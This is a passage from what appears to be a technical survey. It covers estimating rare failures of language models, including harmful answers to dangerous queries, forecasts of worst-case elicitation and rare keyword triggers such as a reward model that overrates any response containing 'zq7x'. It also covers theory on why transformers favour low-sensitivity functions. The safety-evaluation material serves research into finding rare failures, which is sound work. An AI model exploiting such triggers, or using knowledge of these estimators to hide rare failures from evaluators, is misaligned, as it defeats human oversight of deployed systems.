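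The simpler version uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target's score at each position, and makes those tokens more common there. This works best when tokens affect the score separately, so that most of the variation in the score is at frequency 1. It can fail if, for example, the event requires the last two tokens to be the same. The other version takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with higher target scores. It can find combinations of tokens, but only if the score rises along the way, which it wouldn't for a one-string function.

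The other two methods extrapolate from samples instead of searching for inputs that cause the event. The first fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest other score, then estimates the probability from the tail. The second splits each sample's final activation vector into its component along one chosen direction and the remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

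| Method | What has to hold | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | nothing | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | the gap follows a bell curve far into the tail | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | the two parts are independent | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | tokens act mostly separately | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | single changes lead gradually to the event | 1.55 | 1.48 |

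For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were about 11 times too high, or about 3.8 times too low, so even the best results are rough. The method that treats tokens separately did worse on the deeper model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being less linear, with more interactions between tokens.

Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of inputs may be too large for this and calls for methods that don't need such a search. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. No feasible search can find an input that produces a particular output, but treating the output as random gives an estimated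 probability of 1 in 2^256. This estimate relies on independence instead of smoothness, so it works even for a function that is as rough as possible.

Several methods often returned exactly 0, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to true probabilities. The losses in the table therefore include some help from the known answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods without this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned 0 because it found no input that produced the token. Recombining activations overestimated the probabilities.

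Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with a population of activation vectors and keeps those for which the target token is closest to being the model's top output. It then copies these vectors, changes the copies at random, rejects any change that moves the target token back below the cutoff for that round, and repeats. If half of the vectors are kept each round, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion. The method requires that the target token can approach the top output gradually, and that the fitted distribution describes extreme activations correctly.

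The new method's estimates were less biased than those from recombination but varied more from token to token. When the evaluation treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods did about equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate.

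Some activation vectors that the new method finds may not correspond to any text, just as most points between token embeddings match no token. The true values are also uncertain, because a probability of one in a billion is estimated from about four hits in 4.3 billion samples, with a relative error of about 48%.

### Rare answers to a fixed question

A chatbot usually chooses its words at random, so failures can also be rare among its answers to a single question. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

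A second language model judged the answers, and its mistakes could account for part of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a question with no harmful answers would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by drawing answers from an altered copy of the model. They add a vector to the copy's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct the count as in importance sampling. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling. The altered copy has to give the same kinds of harmful answers as the original, because any answer it almost never gives will be missing from the estimate. The lowest estimates are also hard to check, since even 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to measure a probability of one in a million.

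*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes smoothness along a path between two models. The method mixes the next-token scores of the original model with those of a model that fails often, measures the failure rate for several mixtures, and extrapolates to the original. On Qwen 3 4B, the method matched ordinary sampling on a measure of ranking accuracy with 20 to 30 times fewer answers.

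A commenter pointed out that this could fail if the second model's only insult is "numbskull". Mixing in that model would make "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the extrapolation would leave out the original model's use of "buffoon".

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and shifts effort toward unfinished answers whose internal representations suggest a failure is near. This can help only if the representations change before the failure occurs.

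### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues estimate how bad the worst query will be among many more queries than they can test. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds with a particular unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities show how close the model came to producing the behaviour, even if it never did so in testing.

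The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the highest probabilities follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose one test query in 100 has a probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above 10^−4.5, and one in 100,000 will have a probability above about 10^−3.4, or 0.0004. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest test scores.

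One test of this method used 100 to 1,000 queries requesting dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 such queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

This method requires no smoothness between neighbouring texts. Two rewordings of a question can have very different probabilities, as long as the highest values in the whole collection follow the curve. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates for a related forecast. They randomly split the rewordings into 30% for testing and 70% for checking, and their worst-case forecast was reliable. But most questions probably had rewordings in both parts, which makes the task easier than forecasting for new questions.

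The forecast can fail when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If no test query contains a certain trigger, the ten highest scores contain no information about it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that this makes the forecast too low, although random noise usually makes it too high. The paper also tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using the probability that the response began with an offensive word as the score. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

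As a remedy, the paper trains models to make their failures more predictable. During training, it repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small part and a large part, uses the small part to forecast the highest scores in the large part, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. Both parts come from the same set, so this training can't prepare the forecast for a trigger the set doesn't contain.

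## Why transformers favour low-sensitivity functions

Many functions can fit the same training examples, but training is more likely to produce some than others. ReLU networks tend to fit low-frequency components first. Transformers similarly favour functions with low average sensitivity, in which few single-bit flips change the output for a typical string. On n bits, the average sensitivity is n for PARITY, about 0.8√n for MAJORITY and 1 for FIRST.

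To explain this preference, we need to distinguish three questions: whether any setting of the weights computes a given function, what share of settings compute it, and whether training finds one.

### Transformers with random weights

The first systematic evidence appears to come from Bhattamishra and colleagues, who compared transformers with LSTMs in 2022. They drew all the weights at random and didn't train the networks, so each one computed some arbitrary function of a bit string. They then estimated the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes each network's output, using 10,000 strings per network, usually 20 bits long.

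If every Boolean function were equally likely, these probabilities would cluster around 0.5. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the probabilities for most transformers were close to 0. Those for LSTMs were higher but still below 0.5. With Xavier initialisation, a common way of setting weights before training, both kinds of network had low sensitivity. The difference between them was smaller, but the transformers' sensitivity was still somewhat lower.

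If we trained a network by drawing random weights until one draw fit all the training examples, we would favour the functions that random weights produce most often. If two functions fit the examples and random weights produce one 1,000 times as often as the other, this search is 1,000 times as likely to end with that one. Real training follows gradients, but Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence from a range of networks that it ends at each function with roughly the same probability as this random search.

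They also trained networks on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits, each labelled by a coin toss. The chance that at least one pair of those strings differs by a single bit is about 1 in 55,000, so the labels contain almost no direct information about how flipping one bit should affect the output. Sensitivity rose during training in both transformers and LSTMs, but by the time they fitted every label, the transformers consistently had lower sensitivity.

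### Sparse parities and wrong labels

A sparse parity is the parity of a few chosen bits, and the other bits don't affect it. Bhattamishra and colleagues used four relevant bits out of 40, trained on 30,000 strings and tested on 10,000 others. They did the same for the parity of all 40 bits.

| Task on 40-bit strings | Average sensitivity | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | 40 | struggled to fit even the training strings | got new strings right |
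| Parity of 4 bits | 4 | got new strings right | fitted every training string, but did little better than chance on new ones |

Full parity suits LSTMs, which read one bit at a time, because they only have to track whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. Sparse parity also requires them to identify which four positions count.

In another experiment, between 5% and 20% of the training labels were flipped. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the transformers' accuracy on the training strings settled at 90%, while their accuracy on new, correctly labelled strings reached 100%. They had learned the rule without fitting the wrong labels. The LSTMs fit the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new strings. After much longer training, some transformers also began to fit the wrong labels.

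The transformers could learn the four-bit parity from 2,500 examples, but with 1,000 they memorised the examples in every run. They also did not generalise well when five bits out of 100 were relevant. Both kinds of network learned both tasks on strings of up to 20 bits, and they performed about equally on related tasks with strings of varying length.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also warn that a preference for low sensitivity doesn't directly explain the results on sparse parities. There are 91,390 ways to choose four positions out of 40, and all of them give parities with the same average sensitivity, so the preference cannot help a network find the right four.

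### How attention dilutes a single bit

These experiments did not explain why transformers have this preference. Hahn and Rofin's explanation starts with the weighted averages in self-attention. If 100 positions have equal weight, flipping one bit from −1 to 1 changes the average by only 0.02.

The weights can differ between positions. A position's weight is e^a, where a is its dot product, divided by the sum of these terms over all n positions. If every dot product lies between −A and A, no weight can exceed e^(2A)/n. So for fixed A, one bit's influence on any other position shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and this holds for any fixed number of layers.

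PARITY then looks hard, because every flip has to change the output by the full amount. By the same argument FIRST should also be hard, but transformers learn it easily. They can do this by giving the first position a much larger dot product than the others. For the first of n positions to receive half of the total weight, its dot product has to be ln(n − 1) higher than the others, which is 4.6 for 101 positions and 9.2 for 10,001.

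Hahn and Rofin prove that, for nearly all bit strings, the combined influence of all n bits on the first-layer attention weights at any one position grows no faster than log n, however large the first layer's dot products are. A single bit can still have a large influence, as in FIRST, but not every bit can.

The exceptions to low sensitivity are strings such as the all-zeros string. If a layer attends strongly to any 1, flipping any bit of that string changes the layer's output. A long random string is already about half ones, so one more makes little difference.

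### How layer normalisation amplifies it

Layer normalisation can undo the dilution. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by

√(variance of the entries + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the entries are nearly equal, their variance is close to zero, and the division greatly enlarges the differences between them.

For example, suppose a layer averages an odd number of bits, each 1 or −1, and stores the average m as the vector (m, −m). The two entries have mean 0 and variance m². With ε = 0, normalisation divides them by |m|, which gives (1, −1) if m is positive and (−1, 1) if it is negative, so MEAN becomes MAJORITY. If 51 of 101 bits are 1, m is 1/101, and normalisation multiplies it by 101. With ε = 0.00001, the factor cannot exceed about 316.

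Hahn and Rofin summarise this amplification in a quantity called the blowup. For each layer, they take the largest factor at any position and add 1, then multiply the results across layers. Their first main result is that

C · (average of blowup² over all strings) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where H is the number of parallel attention operations in a layer, and C depends on the size of the weights. The table gives the first term on the right.

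| Function | 100 bits | 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 4.7 | 33 | 269 |
| MAJORITY | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| FIRST | 0.047 | 0.0033 | 0.00027 |

Only the growth along each row matters, since C can be very large. To keep computing PARITY as strings get longer, a transformer needs either larger weights or more amplification. The bound requires no such growth for the other two functions. MAJORITY needs strong amplification on nearly tied strings, but these are too rare to raise the average much.

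### Why strong amplification is fragile

Strong amplification works only if the entries of a vector are almost equal, and a small change to the weights can make them unequal enough to prevent it. In the example with (m, −m), a close vote gives vectors of roughly (0.01, −0.01) or (−0.01, 0.01), which normalisation turns into (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If a change to the weights adds 0.1 to the first entry, the vectors become (0.11, −0.01) and (0.09, 0.01). Normalisation then turns both into (1, −1), so the bit that decided the vote no longer has any effect.

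The entries of a wider vector are even less likely to stay nearly equal. Kövér and colleagues bound the probability that a random shift leaves the variance close to zero. For a vector of 16 entries, each shifted at random by up to 0.1, the probability of an amplification above 1,000 is at most about 10^−21.

Slightly changing the weights of a highly sensitive transformer usually lowers its sensitivity on long strings, so it must then compute a noticeably different function. For example, the Fourier expansion of PARITY has all its energy, 1, on the product of all n bits. Suppose the changed transformer has an average sensitivity of 100 on strings of 10,000 bits. Average sensitivity is the sum of frequency times energy, so the transformer's energy on that product is at most 100/10,000 = 0.01, and its coefficient is at most 0.1. Its mean squared difference from PARITY is therefore at least (1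 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about sharpness, which here means steepness with respect to the weights, not the text. Let T_θ(x) be the output on string x with weights θ. The sharpness L(ρ, n) is the average of

( T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x) )²

over all strings x of n bits and all changes Δ of length ρ. Their second main result, Theorem 6, applies if the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the vectors have more than 12 entries per layer of the network. It states that

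lim (ρ → 0) lim inf (n → ∞) L(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf (n → ∞) (average sensitivity) / (2n) − δ.

The correction δ is the number of layers times a quantity that falls exponentially as the vectors get wider. The width condition is easy to meet. For example, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 32 layers, so its vectors need more than 384 entries, and they have 4,096. If the outputs are exactly −1 and 1, the factor of 2 disappears.

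For PARITY, the lower bound is then close to 1. A model that output 0 for every string would have the same mean squared difference from PARITY, so on long strings even a tiny random change can leave the transformer no better than that model. For FIRST and MAJORITY, the average sensitivity divided by n tends to 0, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

For strings of a fixed length, a small enough change to the weights may do no harm, but the largest harmless change shrinks as the strings get longer. Weights that compute PARITY at every length therefore have to be exactly right. If training only gets close to them, the transformer can be correct on short strings and fail on long ones, which is how transformers trained on PARITY typically behave.

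A minimum of the training loss is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it. To the extent that training tends to end in flatter minima, it favours functions with lower sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin show that this also applies to strings outside the training set. The bound still holds on average over random training sets when they measure sharpness only on the training strings, even if no two of these are neighbours.

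### From low sensitivity to low degree

The same theorem supports a related claim about frequency. According to Hahn and Rofin, Abbe and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks trained on only some of the possible inputs favour combinations of terms that each depend on few bits. Abbe and colleagues proved this for two simpler kinds of network, but for transformers their only evidence was experiments on three example functions.

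Theorem 6 covers transformers in general because average sensitivity is the energy-weighted mean of the frequencies. A function with a substantial share of its energy at frequencies proportional to n therefore sits in a sharp minimum when strings are long. This is weaker than a preference for low degree because it allows high frequencies that carry little energy.

### Measurements on strings of 4 to 30 bits

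Hahn and Rofin tested the predictions by training transformers on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each function and length. They kept only the runs that learned the function almost perfectly, then measured how much the outputs changed when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights.

Sharpness rose steadily with string length for PARITY, but was orders of magnitude lower and rose little for the other three functions. Networks with smaller weights had a larger blowup, as the bound on C and blowup predicts. Longer strings required larger weights or a larger blowup for PARITY, while length made no visible difference for the other functions.

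Discarding failed runs makes sense for studying what successful solutions look like. The results show that transformers can sometimes learn PARITY at these lengths, but not how often training succeeds.

In 39 successful runs on 25-bit PARITY, the average loss fell suddenly. At the same point, sharpness jumped and the blowup rose slightly but abruptly. As training continued, weight decay shrank the weights, and the blowup grew exponentially to compensate. Sharpness declined again but did not return to zero. The networks thus appear to have found a steep, narrow minimum instead of approaching the solution gradually.

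In a separate experiment, Hahn and Rofin tested which functions transformers learn when many functions fit the training data. They labelled all 1,024 strings of 10 bits at random, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and used it to label the rest. A random function on 10 bits has an average sensitivity of about 5, and filling in the missing labels by coin toss would also give about 5. The functions completed by the transformers had lower average sensitivity, and the smallest training sets produced the lowest.

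They then trained new transformers on all 1,024 labels of either the original random function or a completed one. The minima for the completed functions were less sharp, which fits the theory. But transformers had produced the completed functions, so other transformers may fit them more easily for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. The missing labels also had no right answer, so the experiment measures a preference but can't show whether it is helpful.

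### Why intermediate steps make parity easy

A transformer that writes intermediate results to a scratchpad can easily compute PARITY. For the string 1011, it would record after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even: odd, odd, even, odd. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so its sensitivity is at most 2, however long the string is.

Hahn and Rofin prove the same for any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If the transformer writes down every state, the sensitivity of each step has an upper limit that doesn't depend on input length. They also trained a transformer to write out the running parities. Its sharpness stayed low and hardly increased as strings got longer, even at around 300 bits.

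The complete procedure still computes PARITY, so flipping any bit still reverses the final answer. The scratchpad only divides this sensitivity among many steps, and each step can introduce an error. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, all 300 steps are correct only 74% of the time.

### With a positive constant, long strings defeat every fixed transformer

In work presented at ICML 2026, Kövér and colleagues studied the whole sensitivity profile instead of the average. They require a transformer to answer with a fixed margin ξ, meaning a score of at least ξ for one label and at most −ξ for the other.

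In practice, developers set the constant ε in layer normalisation above zero, so no layer can amplify a difference by more than 1/√ε. If the weights are fixed, attention dilutes each bit's influence in proportion to 1/N on strings of N bits, so flipping one bit changes the score by at most c/N for some constant c. Changing the label requires the score to move by at least 2ξ, so no single flip can change it once N exceeds c/(2ξ). With c = 1,000 and ξ = 0.5, that threshold is 1,000 bits.

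Every non-constant function has at least one flip that changes its output. So with positive ε, no fixed transformer can recognise any non-constant function with a fixed margin at all lengths. Kövér and colleagues also show that, for transformers of a given design with weights of limited size, the number of functions they can recognise at length N has an upper bound that does not depend on N. The number of possible functions is 2^(2^N), which grows doubly exponentially with N.

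A transformer can compute something like MEAN, whose sign gives MAJORITY. But when the vote is close, the score for a string of length N lies within 1/N of 0, so the margin shrinks toward 0 as strings get longer.

### With the constant at zero, some strings never react

With ε = 0, amplification has no upper limit, and some weights compute PARITY at every length. Kövér and colleagues ask how common such weights are. They draw the weights uniformly from a bounded region and prove that, with probability 1, the transformer has at least

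N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 for every sufficiently large N, where D is the width of the vectors and L the number of layers.

The proof begins with a single string. Because random weights rarely leave a vector's entries nearly equal, the blowup on that string and its neighbours is probably too small to outweigh attention's damping, so no flip changes the label. The probability of an exception falls as a power of N. If that power is large enough, the proof can cover many strings at each length, and the exception probabilities still have a finite sum over all lengths. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, exceptions then almost surely occur at only finitely many lengths.

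With a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the exponent is about 59. At 1,000 bits, N^59 is 10^177. There are roughly 10^301 strings of that length, so the theorem covers only a tiny fraction of them.

The effect was much stronger in experiments. For each of four ways of drawing the weights, Kövér and colleagues computed the sensitivity of 100-bit strings under 500 random transformers. The vast majority of strings had sensitivity at or near 0. They suspect that the true number of such strings grows exponentially. But these transformers used a small positive ε, so the experiments do not test the theorem for ε = 0 on its own.

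Transformers could have low sensitivity only because many functions do. To rule this out, Kövér and colleagues compare them with a random Boolean function. A given string has sensitivity 0 if all N neighbours share its output, which has probability 2^−N in a random function. With 2^N strings, the expected number with sensitivity 0 is exactly 1, and the probability of at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. For a random transformer, that probability is 1 at large N. These probabilities understate the difference, since a random function has one such string on average, while the wide transformer above has at least N^59.

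### Why training finds FIRST anyway

If a function has no strings of sensitivity 0, the theorem implies that the weights that compute it at all lengths have zero volume, so a random draw will almost surely miss them. PARITY is one such function. FIRST is another, because flipping the first bit always changes its output. In their abstract, Kövér and colleagues call all such functions "provably unlearnable".

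Yet in the experiments, every transformer trained on FIRST with 100-bit strings learned it perfectly. The table separates the questions that the word "unlearnable" conflates.

| Function | Can some weights compute it at all lengths, with ε = 0? | Share of weight settings that do | Training on 100-bit strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | yes | zero | failed |
| FIRST | yes | zero | always succeeded |
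| MAJORITY | yes, at least for odd lengths | not settled | always succeeded |

The volume result is about weights that work at all lengths, whereas training only has to find weights that work at the lengths of its examples. The region of weights that computes FIRST on 100-bit strings can have positive volume, even if that volume shrinks towards zero as strings get longer.

For FIRST, the limit also takes effect only at very long lengths. If the first position's dot product is 20 higher than the others, it keeps at least half of the attention weight in sequences of up to about 485 million tokens. The two theories treat FIRST differently because Hahn and Rofin allow the first layer's dot products to grow with log n, which is all that FIRST needs, whereas Kövér and colleagues fix the range of the weights and then let the length grow indefinitely.

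The theorem gives no result for MAJORITY, because exponentially many strings are far from a tie and have sensitivity 0. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the set of weights that compute MAJORITY has positive volume. If they mean weights that compute it at all lengths at once, the conjecture seems to conflict with a step in their proof. When a string has one more 1 than it has 0s, flipping any 1 changes MAJORITY's output. But according to that step, the probability that a given flip changes a random transformer's output by a fixed amount tends to zero as the strings get longer, provided that the vectors are wide enough for the number of layers. The share of weights that handle even this one flip correctly at every length would then be zero.

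The same reasoning would apply to any function that doesn't become constant on long strings, so zero volume over all lengths can't explain why transformers learn MAJORITY and not PARITY. How quickly the volume shrinks with length might explain it, and so might sharpness, which differs between the two functions.

The existence of weights that compute a function is an even poorer guide to what transformers learn in training. Hahn and Rofin give a simple way to compute PARITY using only MAJORITY and comparisons of position. It checks, for each 1 in the string, whether more than half of all the ones appear at or before it. The number of ones is odd exactly if the answer is yes for more than half of them. With three ones, the answer is yes for the second and third, which is a majority, but with four it is yes for only the third and fourth, which is exactly half. Transformers easily learn MAJORITY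 and position comparisons separately but struggle to learn this combination. Average sensitivity accounts for the difficulty, since each MAJORITY contributes a factor of order √n and their product is of order n.

### How far the proofs reach

The theorems describe what happens as strings grow without limit, and their constants can be enormous. In the first bound by Hahn and Rofin, C grows exponentially with the product of the vector width and the size of the attention matrices above the first layer. With a width of 4,096 and matrix sizes that add up to only 1, C exceeds 10^7,000. The bound would require no extra amplification for PARITY on strings of fewer than about 10^14,000 bits. Effects appear at 4 to 30 bits, so the bound is far too loose to predict the length at which training begins to fail.

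Both sets of proofs cover encoders that produce a single output and in which every position can attend to the whole string. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether left-to-right decoders have the same limitations. Their proofs also cover only the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes through it.

A preference for low average sensitivity still allows rare failures. A mistake on a single string barely changes the average, so Theorem 6 implies no extra penalty for it. The guarantee that some strings have sensitivity 0 doesn't rule out such failures either, because it doesn't limit the sensitivity of the other strings.

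Attention is especially well suited to producing keyword faults, such as the reward model that overrates any response containing "zq7x". A layer can detect the token by giving it a very large dot product, as in the exceptional case of a layer that attends to any 1. On random bits, strings without a 1 are so rare that the proof can exclude them. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, almost every text lacks "zq7x", and adding it at any position would change the score.

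## Whether the low-sensitivity bias holds for natural language

The theorems on average sensitivity assume that inputs are bit strings, all equally likely, and real text doesn't fit this assumption. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes this limit and adds that the theory's label "Easy" means only that the theory doesn't predict a task to be hard. Whether transformers are biased toward low sensitivity on text therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the answer depends on how the experiment defines sensitivity.

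### Noise on one token at a time

*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs on two datasets of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the two sentences mean the same thing. MRPC has 5,801 pairs, and QQP has over 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora.

Sensitivity is the share of tokens in a text for which adding random noise to that token's embedding alone changes the predicted label, averaged over texts. Each network had four layers and started from random weights.

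| Network | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa with ReLU instead of softmax in attention | 0.001 | 0.02 |

For an MRPC pair with 40 tokens, these averages mean that noise changes the LSTM's label at six tokens and RoBERTa's at 0.08. The LSTM was 75 times as sensitive as RoBERTa on MRPC but three times as sensitive on QQP. It was also more sensitive before training. GPT-2, a left-to-right model, fell between the two on QQP.

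The noise is much larger than the "small perturbations" the paper describes. Before adding it, Vasudeva and colleagues normalise the embeddings so that their entries have a variance of about 1. The noise has a variance of 15, so it is about √15 = 3.9 times as long as the embedding. Two unrelated normalised embeddings are about 1.4 embedding lengths apart. They chose noise over random replacement tokens to stay close to the original token, but this noise moves the embedding nearly three times as far as an unrelated token would. A test on QQP with a variance of 4 gave similar results, but that noise is still twice as long as the embedding. The experiment therefore measures the effect of making a word unrecognisable, which is closer to masking it than to swapping "good" for "great".

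A classifier that gives every pair the same label has a sensitivity of 0, so low sensitivity is informative only if the classifier has learned the task. For images, Vasudeva and colleagues compared networks with similar training accuracy. In one comparison, two pretrained networks both had 85% accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, but the transformer had a sensitivity of 0.019 and the convolutional network 0.034. For text, they describe matching the networks by number of layers.

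The values also don't show whether RoBERTa is less sensitive than it should be. An embedding with this much noise doesn't match any word, so the altered input has no correct label to compare with RoBERTa's prediction.

### A preference for low sensitivity or for few tokens?

On bit strings, functions that depend on few positions also have low sensitivity, so a preference for one can look like a preference for the other. Vasudeva and colleagues distinguished the two preferences using artificial texts of 50 tokens and a transformer with one attention layer.

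Each label has one token of its own, called its sparse token, and a group of tokens called its frequent tokens. A text contains one or more copies of its label's sparse token. It also contains frequent tokens from both labels, with more from the correct one. A model can therefore label every text correctly either by looking for the sparse token or by checking which label's frequent tokens appear more often.

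| Copies of the sparse token | Frequent tokens, correct label against other label | Sensitivity of the sparse-token rule | Sensitivity of the frequent-token rule | Rule the transformer learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 against 2 | 0 | 0.29 | sparse token |
| 1 | 12 against 5 | 0.03 | 0 | frequent tokens |

Here they measured sensitivity by replacing one token at random. When a sequence has three copies of the sparse token, one replacement leaves at least two of them but can erase a lead of one among the frequent tokens. When it has only one copy, one replacement can remove the sparse token but can't overturn a lead of seven among the frequent tokens.

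Replacing the sparse token in each test text with the other label's sparse token showed which rule the transformer had learned. Accuracy fell to 0 in the first setting and stayed high in the second. So the transformer relied on the sparse token only when this gave the less sensitive function.

A bias towards large margins would also fit the results in these two settings. Suppose a linear classifier scores a text from its token counts, with a weight vector of length 1. In the first setting, the sparse-token rule has a margin of 3/√2 = 2.1, and the frequent-token rule, which spreads its weight over 32 tokens, has a margin of 1/√32 = 0.18. In the second setting, the margins are 0.71 for the sparse-token rule and 1.1 for the frequent-token rule. The less sensitive rule has the larger margin in both settings, so the experiment can't show whether training favoured low sensitivity or a large margin.

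### A proof for attention without softmax

Vasudeva and colleagues also prove what they call a weak spectral bias on bit strings. Their proof covers very wide transformers that stay close to their random starting weights during training. Such a network learns each wave of the Fourier expansion at a rate proportional to a number μₖ, which depends only on the wave's frequency k. They show that

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

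so among waves of even frequency, the network never learns a faster wave more quickly than a slower one, and the same is true among waves of odd frequency. (A sentence that introduces the result has the direction reversed.) The result doesn't compare even frequencies with odd ones. For example, it leaves open whether the network learns FIRST, with frequency 1, more quickly than PARITY on 20 bits, with frequency 20.

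The proof assumes linear attention, which uses the dot products as weights without passing them through softmax. The same inequalities hold for ordinary fully connected networks, as Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge, so the inequalities can't explain why transformers are less sensitive than other networks.

### Attention layers that react strongly to one word

Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They define the word sensitivity of a layer φ at a text X as

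max |φ(X with Δ added to one embedding) − φ(X)| / |φ(X)|,

where the maximum covers every position and every vector Δ up to the length of an embedding. A value of 1 means that changing one embedding can alter the layer's output by as much as the output's own length.

For a fully connected layer with random weights that reads a text of n tokens, word sensitivity provably shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. For an attention layer with random weights, it provably stays above a fixed constant. The proof for attention uses a change to one token that gives it a large dot product with many other tokens. Softmax then moves nearly all of those tokens' attention to the changed token, which changes their outputs.

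The theorem requires the text length n to grow no faster than d/(log d)⁴, where d is the embedding size. For BERT, where d is 768, this expression is about 0.4, so whether the theorem covers real texts depends on unspecified constants. The simulations are more convincing. With BERT's embeddings of film reviews, word sensitivity stayed above 1 even for long texts. In a pretrained BERT, Bombari and Mondelli altered one token in a text of about 200 tokens so that it attracted attention. This greatly changed the vectors after the first layer, and the change grew in later layers.

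Bombari and Mondelli consider high sensitivity useful because one word can change the meaning of a sentence, as in "I love her much" and "I love her smile". They show what happens without it. Suppose two texts differ in one word and have the correct labels 1 and −1, but a model gives them scores only γ apart. The model has a random layer, which stays fixed, and a linear head, which can learn. If training corrects the score of one text and the random layer is fully connected, the squared error on the other text is at least

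(2 − γ)²,

apart from a term that vanishes for long texts. With γ = 0.5, the error is at least 2.25. The layer gives both texts almost the same features, so training moves their scores together and the model misses the jump. With an attention layer, the error in experiments could be close to 0 even when γ was. However, the altered embeddings in these experiments came from an optimiser and need not match any real word. Bombari and Mondelli leave the restriction to actual tokens for future work.

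### Do the two results conflict?

Both papers use the word "sensitivity", but they measure different things.

| | Vasudeva and colleagues | Bombari and Mondelli |
|---|---|---|
| Network | trained transformer | mainly one attention layer with random weights |
| Change to a token | random noise, about 3.9 embedding lengths | worst possible change, at most 1 embedding length |
| Measured output | the predicted label | all of the layer's output vectors |
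| Summary | average over tokens and texts | maximum for one text |
| Compared with | LSTM | fully connected layer |

The direction of the change matters more than its length. In 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√768 = 0.036 with any fixed direction. Noise 3.9 lengths long therefore moves an embedding only about 0.14 lengths along the direction that attracts the most attention, while a change chosen to move it in that direction moves it a full length.

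Sensitivity also depends on which output is measured. A linear head with weights w uses only the component of the representation along w, so a layer's output can change greatly in directions orthogonal to w without changing the label. An attention layer can therefore have high word sensitivity even if the classifier containing it has low average sensitivity.

The two papers come closest to conflicting when they compare attention with fully connected networks. On small images of clothing, Vasudeva and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.010 for a transformer and 0.051 to 0.056 for fully connected networks. Bombari and Mondelli instead found attention more sensitive than fully connected networks. Both rankings can be correct, because Vasudeva and colleagues average over random noise while Bombari and Mondelli look for the worst change.

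Results in both papers suggest that softmax attention allows greater sensitivity than ReLU attention. In the text experiments, RoBERTa was slightly less sensitive with ReLU than with softmax. In the simulations with random layers, word sensitivity appeared to decline with text length when ReLU replaced softmax. Softmax can concentrate attention on one token, so the model can respond strongly to it.

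High word sensitivity is also compatible with the theorems on long bit strings. Those theorems apply when the embeddings have a fixed size and the strings grow without limit, whereas Bombari and Mondelli require the embeddings to grow faster than the text.

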